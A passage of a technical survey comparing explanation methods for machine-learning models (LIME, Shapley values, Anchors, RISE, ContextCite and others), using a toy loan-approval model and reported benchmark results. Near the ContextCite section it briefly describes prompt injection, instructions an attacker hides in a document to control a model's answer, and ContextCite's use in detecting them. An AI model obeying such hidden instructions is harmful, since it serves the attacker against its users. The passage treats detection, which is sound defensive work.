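The delays and the letter together now get 0.229, less than the delays had alone, and A gains from a column unrelated to checking accounts. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result. They warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could report different numbers for a sensitive feature, depending on whether the auditors count a perfectly correlated feature as a separate player.

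Some people want the letter to get credit, because a conditional attribution, unlike an interventional one, can reveal that a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. But conditional averages require a model of how all the features depend on one another. The interventional version avoids this by querying the model on inputs that may never occur, such as applicants with a reminder letter and no late payments. Frye and colleagues suggested averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give the letter no credit. Kumar and colleagues point out that the result then depends on how much the analyst knows about causes.

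### Do the axioms answer anyone's question?

The case for Shapley values rests largely on the axioms. Lundberg and Lee argue that any additive explanation that departs from Shapley values must either fail to add up to the prediction or be inconsistent, meaning that a feature's attribution can fall even though the feature's effect on the output has grown. LIME's explanation of the loan applicant's flag, for example, does not add up to the prediction.

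Kumar and colleagues object that a unique solution to a fair-division problem may not be what someone asking for an explanation wants. Shapley values account for the difference between this applicant's output and the average, but few people refused a loan would phrase their question that way. The values don't show what guarantees a flag, which the loan officer wants to know, or what would remove it, which the applicant wants to know. A and B get 0.42 and 0.29, but those values don't show that changing either feature would take the output from 1 to 0.

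Some evidence supports the other side. Lundberg and Lee told 52 online workers a story about three men who together earn $1 for each question their best scorer answers correctly. The men get five, four and none right, so they earn $5 together. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and nothing. In this test and a similar one about symptoms, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods. However, the experiment asked people to divide credit, so it can't show whether they would want credit divided when they need to understand a decision.

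### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values are misleading even as a ranking of features. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set (a sufficient condition with no unnecessary parts), and irrelevant otherwise. The only minimal sufficient set for our applicant is A and B, so "no other loan" is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −1/12.

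An irrelevant feature can outrank the relevant ones. For example, a bank might flag every applicant without a guarantor, and flag those with one only if three further conditions all hold. The four facts are independent, each with a probability of one half. An applicant who has a guarantor and meets all three conditions is flagged. The three conditions guarantee the flag on their own, so the guarantor is irrelevant by this definition. But the guarantor's Shapley value is −17/64, while each of the three conditions gets only 15/64, so a chart sorted by bar length would put the guarantor at the top. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist among yes/no models with any number of features.

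A defender of Shapley values can reply that −17/64 correctly measures something else, namely how a feature changes the expected prediction when other features may be unknown. The bank flags 9/16 of all applicants but only 1/8 of those with a guarantor. Having a guarantor is therefore a strong reason to expect no flag, and the three conditions had to outweigh it. "No other loan" also makes a flag less likely as long as we don't know about the payment delays. A minimal sufficient set leaves such facts out because, given the other features, they aren't needed to guarantee the prediction.

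This reply seems correct, and it weakens the claim that the Shapley value is flawed for explanation in general. But it doesn't help a reader who mistakes the longest bar for the main reason for the flag, which is the error that worries Huang and Marques-Silva. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem arises because the formula counts every set of features, including some that should play no part in an explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva propose scoring features by the minimal sufficient sets they belong to, which would give the guarantor and "no other loan" a score of zero. Their measure requires a list of all such sets, and they concede that it will be difficult to compute for complex models.

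## Choosing the inputs to generate

LIME, MES, Anchors and the Shapley methods explain the same flag in four different ways, partly because they use different probes. A LIME coefficient, an MES score, an anchor's precision and a Shapley value all depend on averages of the model's outputs over a probe distribution. Changing the distribution changes those averages, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. Whoever picks the probes chooses which other applicants to compare this one with, and so partly decides what question is being asked.

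### What the probes compare the applicant with

MES compares the applicant with everyone, because Turner draws his probes from the distribution of inputs he expects the model to receive. This suits a fraud analyst, who sees alerts from the whole customer base and wants to know what separates them from ordinary transactions. But unusual cases have little influence on the explanations. In Turner's illustration with two features, the explanations do not match the classifier at the edges of the plot, and he accepts this because hardly any data lie there. A customer who did fall there could get an explanation that fits other people better.

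LIME compares the applicant mainly with similar applicants, which suits someone who wants to know what mattered in one case. Measuring similarity requires a distance, and how to define it is a matter of judgement when a table mixes numbers and categories. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online book, describes a distance that adds the ordinary distance between numerical columns to the number of mismatched categories, multiplied by a factor that sets how much each mismatch counts. Changing that factor makes probes count as nearer or further away, even if the kernel stays the same.

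Anchors estimates a rule's precision using only inputs that satisfy the rule. This is the right choice for a loan officer who wants to apply the rule to other people, as long as future applicants resemble the generated inputs. But every input generated for the rule "A and B" has both A and B, so these inputs can't show what the model would predict if one of the two were missing.

When a probe changes a feature, the method also needs a source for the new value, as with Shapley values. *Independent replacement* takes the value from the whole column, and *conditional replacement* takes it from cases that resemble the rest of the probe. On tabular data, Anchors falls between the two. It takes the new values from a real row, so they fit each other but may not fit the values that the rule holds fixed.

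### How local should the explanation be?

With yes/no features, LIME's kernel multiplies a probe's weight by the same factor r for every feature that differs from the instance. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that this is equivalent to giving all probes the same weight and letting each feature keep the instance's value with probability

p = 1/(1 + r) = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)),

where σ is the kernel's width. An infinitely wide kernel gives p = 0.5, a coin toss for each feature. As the kernel narrows, p approaches 1 and most probes become copies of the instance.

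The features stay independent, so each of LIME's coefficients for the loan applicant is still the difference between the model's average output on inputs that match the applicant on that feature and its average output on inputs that don't.

- **No checking account (A).** Without an account, the model flags a probe unless it has neither payment delays nor another loan, which has probability (1 − p)p. With an account, it never flags one. The coefficient is 1 − p + p².
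- **Payment delays (B).** With delays, the model flags a probe whenever A holds, with probability p. Without them, it also needs another loan, so the probability is p(1 − p). The difference is p².
- **No other loan.** With no other loan, the model needs both A and B, with probability p². With another loan, A is enough, with probability p. The difference is p² − p.

| p | Factor r | Width σ | A | B | No other loan |
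|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| towards 1 | towards 0 | towards 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the exact effect of changing one thing about this applicant. With equal weights, the coefficient for the delays was a quarter of their real effect on this applicant. So the width of the neighbourhood made the bar chart misleading at least as much as the linear surrogate did.

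A narrower neighbourhood is not always better. For an applicant with A, B and C all true, the coefficients of B and C are both p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, and approaches zero as p approaches 1. Either B or C is enough to keep the flag, so a narrow neighbourhood hides both, as greedy removal did.

The package's default for tables is wide. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the package's source code, gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Garreau and von Luxburg write the package's kernel as exp(−k/(2ν²)) for a probe that differs in k features, with ν as the width. For three yes/no features, p is then about 0.57 and B's coefficient is 0.33, much closer to the first row of the table than to the last. Because the width grows with the number of columns, a probe that differs from the instance in *every* feature always keeps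 41% of the instance's weight. (Garreau and von Luxburg print the default as √(0.75d) for d columns, which would be wider still.)

### When almost nobody has a checking account

Now suppose that 96% of the bank's applicants have no checking account. Payment delays and other loans still each have a probability of 50%, and the three facts are still independent. The model's rule and our applicant stay the same. The model then flags 0.96 × 0.75 = 72% of all applicants.

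| Explanation | 50% have no account | 96% have no account |
|---|---|---|
| MES, single features only | A (S = 0.80) | B (S = 0.60) |
| MES, "and" allowed | A (S = 0.80) | A and B (S = 0.67) |
| Anchors, τ = 0.95 | A and B (precision 1) | B (precision 0.96) |
| Shapley value of A | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shapley value of no other loan | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| LIME's coefficient for A, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 |

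A's score in MES falls to 0.14. Every flagged applicant still lacks an account, but so do 86% of the unflagged ones, so the statement barely separates the two groups. Payment delays apply to 67% of the flagged applicants and 7% of the others. In Anchors, "payment delays" alone now just exceeds the threshold, and its coverage of 0.50 is higher than the 0.48 of "A and B". A's Shapley value drops sharply because nearly all applicants lack an account, so learning that someone has none raises the expected output only from 0.72 to 0.75.

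LIME's coefficient for A doesn't change, because it is a difference between two averages, and the share of probes in each average doesn't affect that difference. The other coefficients can change. B's coefficient stays at 0.25 if the probes remain the eight equally likely combinations. But the LIME package draws categories at their frequencies in the training data, which raises B's coefficient to 0.48 and lowers the one for "no other loan" to −0.48. With independent features and equal weights, a LIME coefficient depends on how common the other features are, not on how common its own feature is.

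That stability comes with a loss of precision. Only about 200 of LIME's default 5,000 probes would have a checking account, and everything the surrogate learns about accounts depends on those 200. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Sampling* points out that the version of LIME for the R programming language may draw no examples of a very rare category. A category found in one row in 5,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 5,000 probes.

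The answers in the second column are better for an analyst who wants to know what distinguishes flagged applicants from the rest, since nearly everyone lacks an account. They are worse for the applicant, because opening an account would still remove the flag and "payment delays" gives no hint of that. That anchor is especially unhelpful to the applicant because its 4% of exceptions are precisely the people who have an account. An auditor who compared two branches of the bank could also conclude that their models work differently when only their customers differ. Reporting the probe distribution with the explanation would prevent that mistake.

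### The theory of tabular LIME: widths and ranges

For numerical columns, the user also chooses how many ranges to divide each column into. Garreau and von Luxburg's closed formula covers any number of ranges and any width. It looks forbidding, but it rearranges into the form used for the loan applicant: the average output when a feature lies in the instance's range, minus the average output when it lies outside. With m ranges per column, the averages are over probes in which each feature stays in the instance's range with probability

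1/(1 + (m − 1)r), where r = exp(−1/(2ν²)).

With ten numerical columns, four ranges per column and the LIME package's default kernel width, the probability after weighting that a generated input falls in the same range as the instance in a given column is 0.27. On average, it therefore matches the instance in fewer than three of the ten columns.

A coefficient can change sign as the kernel goes from very narrow to very wide. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for one feature of a model trained on a wine dataset. They call it worrying, because a user who trusts the explanation would see the feature as raising or lowering the prediction depending on the width. Both signs can be correct, though. For a steroid with an epoxide in Baehrens and colleagues' data, a wide neighbourhood would presumably give the epoxide a positive coefficient and a narrow one a negative coefficient.

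They also state that all the coefficients go to zero as the width does. This is true of the software, but it can't be true of the formula in general, since the loan coefficients tend to 1, 1 and 0, and Garreau and von Luxburg's own result for linear models doesn't involve the width. In the software, a very narrow kernel makes nearly all the weights tiny, so the ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero, outweighs the data. A chart of near-zero bars may therefore be the result of too narrow a kernel, even when the features matter.

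The number of ranges can also erase a feature. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is

λ × (mean in the instance's range − average of the means in the other ranges),

where λ is the model's own coefficient. Take a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10. With four ranges, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An instance at 1 falls in the third range and gets 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33 times λ. With five ranges, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, the instance falls in the middle one, and it gets exactly zero. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this on a linear model with ten features, and moving from four ranges to five took all ten coefficients to almost nothing.

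Assigning zero to a middling value is defensible, because Shapley values also give zero to a feature whose value is average. But with four ranges there is no middle range, so an instance at 0.1 gets +3.33λ and one at −0.1 gets −3.33λ. Two nearly identical applicants therefore get opposite explanations. Applicants at 0.1 and 4.9 get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, because the result depends only on which ranges the instance falls in.

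*Explaining the Explainer* had already advised against drawing strong conclusions from the size of the coefficients. In one of its experiments, the model was equally sensitive to two features at the instance, but LIME gave one of them a much larger coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, for which the coefficients stabilize with a reasonable number of probes, and they consider the default satisfactory. This is good advice for getting repeatable coefficients, but widening the kernel makes them less informative about what would have changed the decision for our applicant.

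### Combinations that never occur

Because LIME draws each column independently, many of its probes may describe applicants who can't exist. If the bank's data include a column for the reminder letter, which always goes with payment delays, half of the probes will show one without the other. With ten such pairs of columns, fewer than one probe in 1,000 would describe a possible applicant.

Suppose a second model uses the letter where the first uses the delays. The two models agree on every real applicant. Equally weighted independent probes give the first model coefficients of 0.25 for delays and 0 for the letter, and the second model the reverse. Conditional probes can't distinguish the models, because the two columns never differ and the regression has no basis for dividing the 0.25 between them. A developer who wants to know which column the model uses needs the independent probes, including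 the impossible ones, but the difference between the models is irrelevant to a customer.

The example favors independent replacement because both models follow a simple rule everywhere. A flexible model trained only on real applicants could output anything for a letter without delays, and LIME would average those outputs into the coefficients as if they were meaningful. A reader couldn't detect this from the chart alone.

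CALIME, a variant of LIME, infers causal relations between the columns from a reference dataset to keep the probes realistic. In *ABLE*'s comparison on six tabular datasets with three neural networks each, CALIME's surrogate had an average R² of 0.61, against 0.50 for LIME's. Most of the gain came from three datasets, including the breast cancer data, where CALIME scored between 0.88 and 0.91 and LIME between 0.24 and 0.50. On the adult income data, LIME scored higher with all three networks.

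However, CALIME was far less stable than LIME. After a little noise was added to the instance, the overlap between the original and new lists of top five features (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one) averaged 0.44 for CALIME and 0.88 for LIME. CALIME also took nearly a minute or longer to produce an explanation, while LIME took a fifth of a second or less. Conditional replacement of this kind also requires data, which someone who can only query the model may not have.

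### GLIME: drawing nearby probes instead of weighting distant ones

Tan and colleagues argue that sampling probes widely and then down-weighting the distant ones wastes queries when the kernel is narrow. They give the default width for images as 0.25, which makes r about one in ten million. For an image with 20 patches, only about two random probes in 100,000 leave at least 19 patches in place, so nearly every query goes to a probe that gets almost no weight in the fit. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit and shrinks the explanation towards zero, leaving mostly noise.

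To fix this, GLIME builds the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with the probability p given earlier and weights all probes equally. With enough probes, its explanation matches LIME's. A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the instance instead of removing patches, so it measures how the output responds to slight disturbances everywhere rather than to missing patches.

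They tested both on 100 ImageNet photographs, explaining each one with ten random seeds and comparing the top 20 patches. At the default width, the overlap between LIME's runs was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 probes. Both versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 probes.

For GLIME-Binomial, this result is less impressive than it looks. At a width of 0.25, the formula keeps each patch with a probability of about 0.9999999. In 400 probes of an image with 20 patches, there is about a one in a thousand chance that any probe differs from the original photograph. Runs that query the same unaltered photograph 400 times will agree, but they can't reveal which patches matter. The theory gives the result little support either. Tan and colleagues prove that GLIME-Binomial needs exponentially fewer probes than LIME, but the proof compares upper bounds, and at this width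 the bound for GLIME-Binomial still contains a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷. The comparison at wider kernels is more convincing, because the probes do vary there and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer of them than LIME for the same stability.

GLIME's advantage seems to disappear on tabular data. In *ABLE*'s comparison, GLIME and LIME had the same average R², 0.50, and GLIME was only slightly more stable. This makes sense if the tests used something like the package's default width, because every probe then has at least 41% of the instance's weight, so LIME wastes few queries.

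### ABLE: probes on both sides of the decision boundary

A surrogate can learn little from nearby probes that all get the same prediction, so *ABLE* searches for the decision boundary. It makes 150 slightly noisy copies of the instance and changes each one as little as possible until the prediction flips. It then changes each flipped copy until the original prediction returns. This gives 150 pairs of points, with one point on each side of the boundary. The explanation is a logistic regression fitted to these points.

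For our loan applicant, two single changes each remove the flag. Pairs built from these changes would give weight to A and B and none to the other loan, which agrees with LIME's narrow limit.

Three of the four versions of ABLE use the model's gradients to find the flips, so they don't treat the model as a black box. *ABLE* advertises 300 queries against LIME's 5,000, but that figure is for one of these three versions. The fourth version uses only queries, through an attack called HopSkipJump, and took two to four seconds per explanation. Its average R² was 0.83, and it beat LIME in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. Its stability was 0.90, no better than GLIME's.

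The R² figures aren't comparable, however, because each method was scored on probes from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's probes lie within a distance of 0.2 of the instance on standardised features, where a smooth network is close to linear and so easier to fit, while LIME's are spread across the data. ABLE's score of 0.83 therefore doesn't show that it would beat LIME on the same probes. The boundary points may also lie where the classifier had no training data, as Growing Spheres' counterfactuals can.

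### Choosing the most informative probes

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, keep LIME's kernel and choose more carefully which probes to spend queries on. Their method, EAGLE, fits a Bayesian linear surrogate, which returns a measure of uncertainty along with each coefficient. It starts with ten random probes. Then it repeatedly generates 1,000 candidates and queries the ten with the highest values of

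π(z) · zᵀVz,

until it has made 500 queries. Here π(z) is the kernel weight of candidate z, and V is the covariance matrix of the coefficients, which records how uncertain they still are. The product favours candidates that are close to the instance and involve features whose coefficients remain uncertain.

Chugh and colleagues explained 50 instances from each of six datasets, using random forests for the tables and neural networks for the images, and measured the overlap of the top five features between repeated runs:

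| Dataset | LIME | GLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.635 | 0.802 |
| German credit | 0.645 | 0.546 | 0.775 |
| Adult income | 0.669 | 0.559 | 0.822 |
| Magic (gamma rays) | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.785 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.733 | 0.519 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.920 | 0.825 |

EAGLE was the most stable of nine methods on four datasets and came second on the other two. GLIME was the most stable on ImageNet but less stable than LIME on every tabular dataset, so its gains on photographs don't predict how it will perform on loan data.

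EAGLE also needed only 310 to 390 queries to reach the D-efficiency that an earlier Bayesian method, BayesLIME, reached with 500. This is weaker evidence than the stability scores, because D-efficiency measures how far V has shrunk, and EAGLE's selection formula is designed to shrink V. Neither V nor D-efficiency depends on the model's outputs, so EAGLE could choose all 500 probes before making the first query. Unlike ABLE, it therefore can't direct later probes towards a boundary that earlier queries have revealed.

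Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features, but their proof assumes that the model is linear apart from random noise. Any sufficiently varied set of probes gives the same coefficients for a linear model, so choosing them cleverly only saves queries. For a nonlinear model like the loan rule, the coefficients depend on which probes go into the fit. EAGLE's selection changes the mix of probes without correcting for the change, so it may produce different coefficients from LIME's even with the same kernel.

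## Applying the methods to images, text and language models

A table of data is already divided into columns, and its other rows supply replacement values. To explain a prediction about an image or a document, someone must choose which units to remove (pixels, regions, words, sentences or whole documents) and what to replace them with. For a language model, someone must also choose how to turn its text output into a number, because every method described so far needs a number to average or fit.

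### RISE: random masks for images

Removing one pixel at a time would reveal little, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them and a model rarely depends on any single one. LIME groups similar neighbouring pixels into regions, but Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, object that these regions may not match the parts of the picture that matter to the model. Their method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE), needs no regions:

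1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, smooth its edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, which darkens the areas where the grid was 0, and query the model.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then average the masks, weighting each by the model's output for it.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes RISE's score for each pixel, after a correction for how often the masks leave that pixel visible, as the mean prediction when the pixel is included. For a photograph of several sheep, a network also predicted "cow", and the RISE map for that label was strongest on the one black sheep.

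The loan model shows how close RISE is to LIME. Suppose a mask replaces each hidden fact with its opposite. The average output is then 0.75 when "no checking account" stays, 0.5 when "payment delays" stays, and 0.25 when "no other loan" stays. Subtracting the overall average of 0.375 and doubling gives 0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, which are LIME's coefficients when all samples are weighted equally. RISE is therefore much like LIME with a very wide kernel and a shifting grid instead of regions. But RISE's raw values are never negative for a model that outputs probabilities. "No other loan" gets 0.25 although it lowers the output, so a faint area on a RISE map isn't necessarily evidence for the prediction.

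To test the maps, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the predicted probability fell. On ResNet50, the area under this curve was 0.108 for RISE and 0.122 for LIME (lower is better). They also restored pixels to a blurred picture in the same order, and RISE scored 0.727 and LIME 0.694 (higher is better). RISE even beat Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals. However, RISE made 8,000 queries per photograph and LIME made 1,000, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the masks or the extra queries made the difference. Some RISE maps were still noisy, especially for photographs with objects of different sizes.

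### Filling the gap with a plausible background

Black or grey patches create pictures unlike those the model saw in training. Patches can also hide too little, because one in the object's average colour may still show its outline. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing the fill colour on a photograph that a network labels "band-aid", and LIME never ranked the band-aid's region first.

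Their method, LILI, keeps the rest of LIME but uses an image-generating network called LaMa to fill the removed regions with plausible content, a technique called inpainting. Inpainting can also fail, because LIME's regions often leave a thin rim of the object outside the patch. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa reconstructed the hips from this rim. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so LIME would have treated the hips as unimportant. LILI therefore widens each patch by a few pixels.

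Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with LIME and with LIME-G, an earlier version of LIME that uses an older inpainting network:

| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of probes from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency score (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.699 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is complete) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
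| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.9 | 12.3 |

(The saliency scores and times for LIME-G and LILI are for patches widened by three pixels, and the agreement figures are for five.)

LILI's probes are clearly more realistic, but its explanations are only modestly better. An explanation gets a better saliency score if the network can recognise the object from a small crop around the important regions. LILI's lead over LIME is equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same predicted probability. The test used 100 photographs and one network, and the scores varied much more between photographs than between methods. LILI did worse than LIME-G when the patches were widened by eight pixels.

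Repeated runs of LILI agree with each other less than repeated runs of LIME do, probably because the fill for one region depends on which other regions are missing. Lindl and colleagues point out that this dependence can help when an object spans two regions and disappears only if both are missing.

### Turning a written answer into a number

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. With access to these probabilities, one can keep the original answer fixed, remove part of the input, and calculate how probable that answer has become:

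log p(answer | input) = Σ log p(token t | input, earlier tokens of the answer).

This measure doesn't require the model to write a new answer, and it detects changes that wouldn't show up in the generated text. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.99 to 0.6, the model will still usually answer "Canberra". But the measure needs the probabilities of tokens that the model may no longer generate, so a service that reports probabilities only for the tokens it has written isn't enough.

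If the provider returns only text, the model must write a new answer for every probe, and the explainer measures how similar each new answer is to the original one. Similarity depends on wording as well as content. "The capital is Sydney" shares more words with "The capital is Canberra" than the single word "Canberra" does, but gives a different answer. Some measures use another language model to compare meanings, and that model's mistakes then affect the explanation.

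### ContextCite: which sentences led to the answer

People often give a language model documents to work from, known as its context. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask which parts of the context led the model to write a particular statement. Those parts may not support the statement, for example if the model misread them.

ContextCite works as follows:

1. Generate an answer from the full context, and split the context into sentences.
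2. Keep each sentence with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
3. Query the model for p, the probability of the original answer given the remaining sentences.
4. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 32 times or more, and fit a linear surrogate with Lasso. Its coefficients are the sentences' attributions.

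Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this method as roughly LIME with equal weights, extended to generated text. In one of their examples, 32 probes were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs, but Lasso can find a good approximation if most of the coefficients are close to zero. The number of probes needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

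The same queries can explain any statement in the answer, because they give the probability of every token. To explain one statement, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the part of the answer before it. As a result, it can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one. If an answer gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34, ContextCite may find no source in the context for his age.

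Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. With 32 probes, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and *leave-one-out*, which removes one sentence at a time. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most, because it tries them all. However, leave-one-out needs one probe per sentence, which is far more than 32 for the Wikipedia articles in one dataset, which average 166 sentences, but about the same for the news articles, which average 32.

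ContextCite was also used to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's answer. It ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, although two of the four test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent failure, on an article about a town in New York, ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the injected text. The model still refused to summarise the article after the injection was removed, so the explanation was probably right.

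Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. If a sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" in the following sentence may now refer to John. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, their linear surrogate predicted the effects of removals less well, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

### Two passages that state the same fact

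Suppose two passages in the context both give the date of a treaty, and the model answers with that date. Removing either passage alone leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. The score is 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes.

Leave-one-out gives both passages 0, as if neither mattered. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations gives each passage 0.5. With the first passage present, the output is always 1, and without it the output is 1 half the time. The full pattern is

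output = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the passage is present and 0 if not. The last term is the interaction, and its coefficient of −1 means that the second passage adds nothing once the first is there.

Now suppose the question needs one fact from each passage, so that removing either changes the answer. The output is then x₁x₂.

| Method | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
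|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Exact formula, single passages | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Exact formula, interaction | −1 | +1 |

The linear surrogate gives the same coefficients in both cases. Someone who wanted to stop the model from giving this answer would have to remove both passages in one case but only one in the other, and the coefficients don't show which. (Shapley values are also 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.)

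More copies make this worse. With five, each coefficient falls to 1/16, because a copy matters only when the other four are removed. There is also a 36% chance that none of 32 random probes removes all five, and then every coefficient is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear surrogate to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking it on a few extra probes, but those could easily miss this case too.

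*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines 157 facts from long documents, of which 59 had a copy elsewhere, nearly always on another page. The facts were not a random sample, so the share may differ in other documents. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) inserts copies of passages and checks whether attributions split between the copies or stay on one of them.

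A fact the model learned in training can also act as a second copy. If the model learned the treaty's date this way, removing the only passage that states it may not change the answer. ContextCite will then give that passage a low score even though it supports the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) is about this problem.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: searching for interactions

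A context of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and over 75 million groups of five, so a method can't test every possible interaction. *SPEX* (2025) borrows techniques from channel coding, the theory of sending messages reliably over noisy lines, to find the few large interactions without listing every possible one. It can handle more than 1,000 inputs, but it can fail if the model has many interactions of similar size. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 inputs.

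ProxySPEX reduces this number by assuming that large interactions contain smaller ones. For example, if a group of three sentences matters, some of the pairs within it usually matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one member from an important group, the remaining group was also among the most important more than 80% of the time, on average.

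ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the inputs, queries the model, and fits boosted trees to its outputs. Trees suit interactions between inputs because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into a sum of single-input effects and interactions, and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough in two tasks.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with Lasso, the regression ContextCite uses, on four datasets. On average, ProxySPEX fit the model's outputs 15% to 25% better. Lasso's fit stopped improving as the number of queries grew, while ProxySPEX's kept improving, which suggests Lasso was missing interactions and not just short of data. Removing the inputs ProxySPEX chose also changed the output over 20% more than removing those Lasso chose.

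For 100 inputs, these tests used about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, compared with 32 for ContextCite. They don't show whether ProxySPEX would find anything useful with 32 queries. For the question-answering tasks, SPEX and ProxySPEX used the probability of the original answer, so they needed the same access as ContextCite.

ProxySPEX does worse when a large interaction comes without smaller ones. A list of 200 terms is also hard to read and to check against human judgment. The questions in the HotpotQA dataset require facts from several documents. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers compared SPEX's output on these questions with supporting facts that people had marked as a flat set of words. The comparison therefore can't confirm that SPEX combined those facts correctly.

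### MExGen and TokenSHAP

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method designed for long inputs. MExGen first scores whole sentences, then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. It works with or without access to the model's probabilities.

Scoring sentences first, and then words only in the highest-scoring sentences, saves queries. C-LIME, MExGen's version of LIME, removes only a few units at a time and might use ten queries per unit. For a text of 20 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 4,000 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 200, and scoring the words of the two highest-scoring sentences along with the other 18 sentences takes another 580. However, a sentence that repeats another may get a low score at the first stage, so its words never get individual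 scores.

A second version, L-SHAP, estimates Shapley values using only combinations of neighbouring units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared both with leave-one-out and with PartitionSHAP, the standard SHAP software's method for text. They changed up to 20% of each input, starting with the most important parts, and measured the effect on the output. Higher scores are better:

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
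|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries (XSUM), DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries (XSUM), Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/DM), DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/DM), Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions (SQuAD), Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in all five cases, but by wide margins only for DistilBart, a small summarization model. Leave-one-out was at most 0.6 behind C-LIME on both tasks with DistilBart, but it did worse than PartitionSHAP on both tasks with Flan-UL2. Flan-UL2 returned only text, so its scores were computed with a similarity measure and aren't comparable with the others.

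Of the text-only measures, BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, gave explanations closest to those from log-probabilities on the short summaries. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought the BERTScore explanations were faithful to the model than thought the log-probability explanations were. But the survey measured impressions, and in the automated tests log-probabilities worked well whichever scoring measure was used, so they seem the better choice where they are available.

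*TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates a Shapley value for each token in a prompt by random sampling. Shapley values can use either kind of output measure, but measuring similarity requires the model to write a new answer for every query. The paper claims that its method is more faithful, more consistent and closer to human judgments than existing methods.

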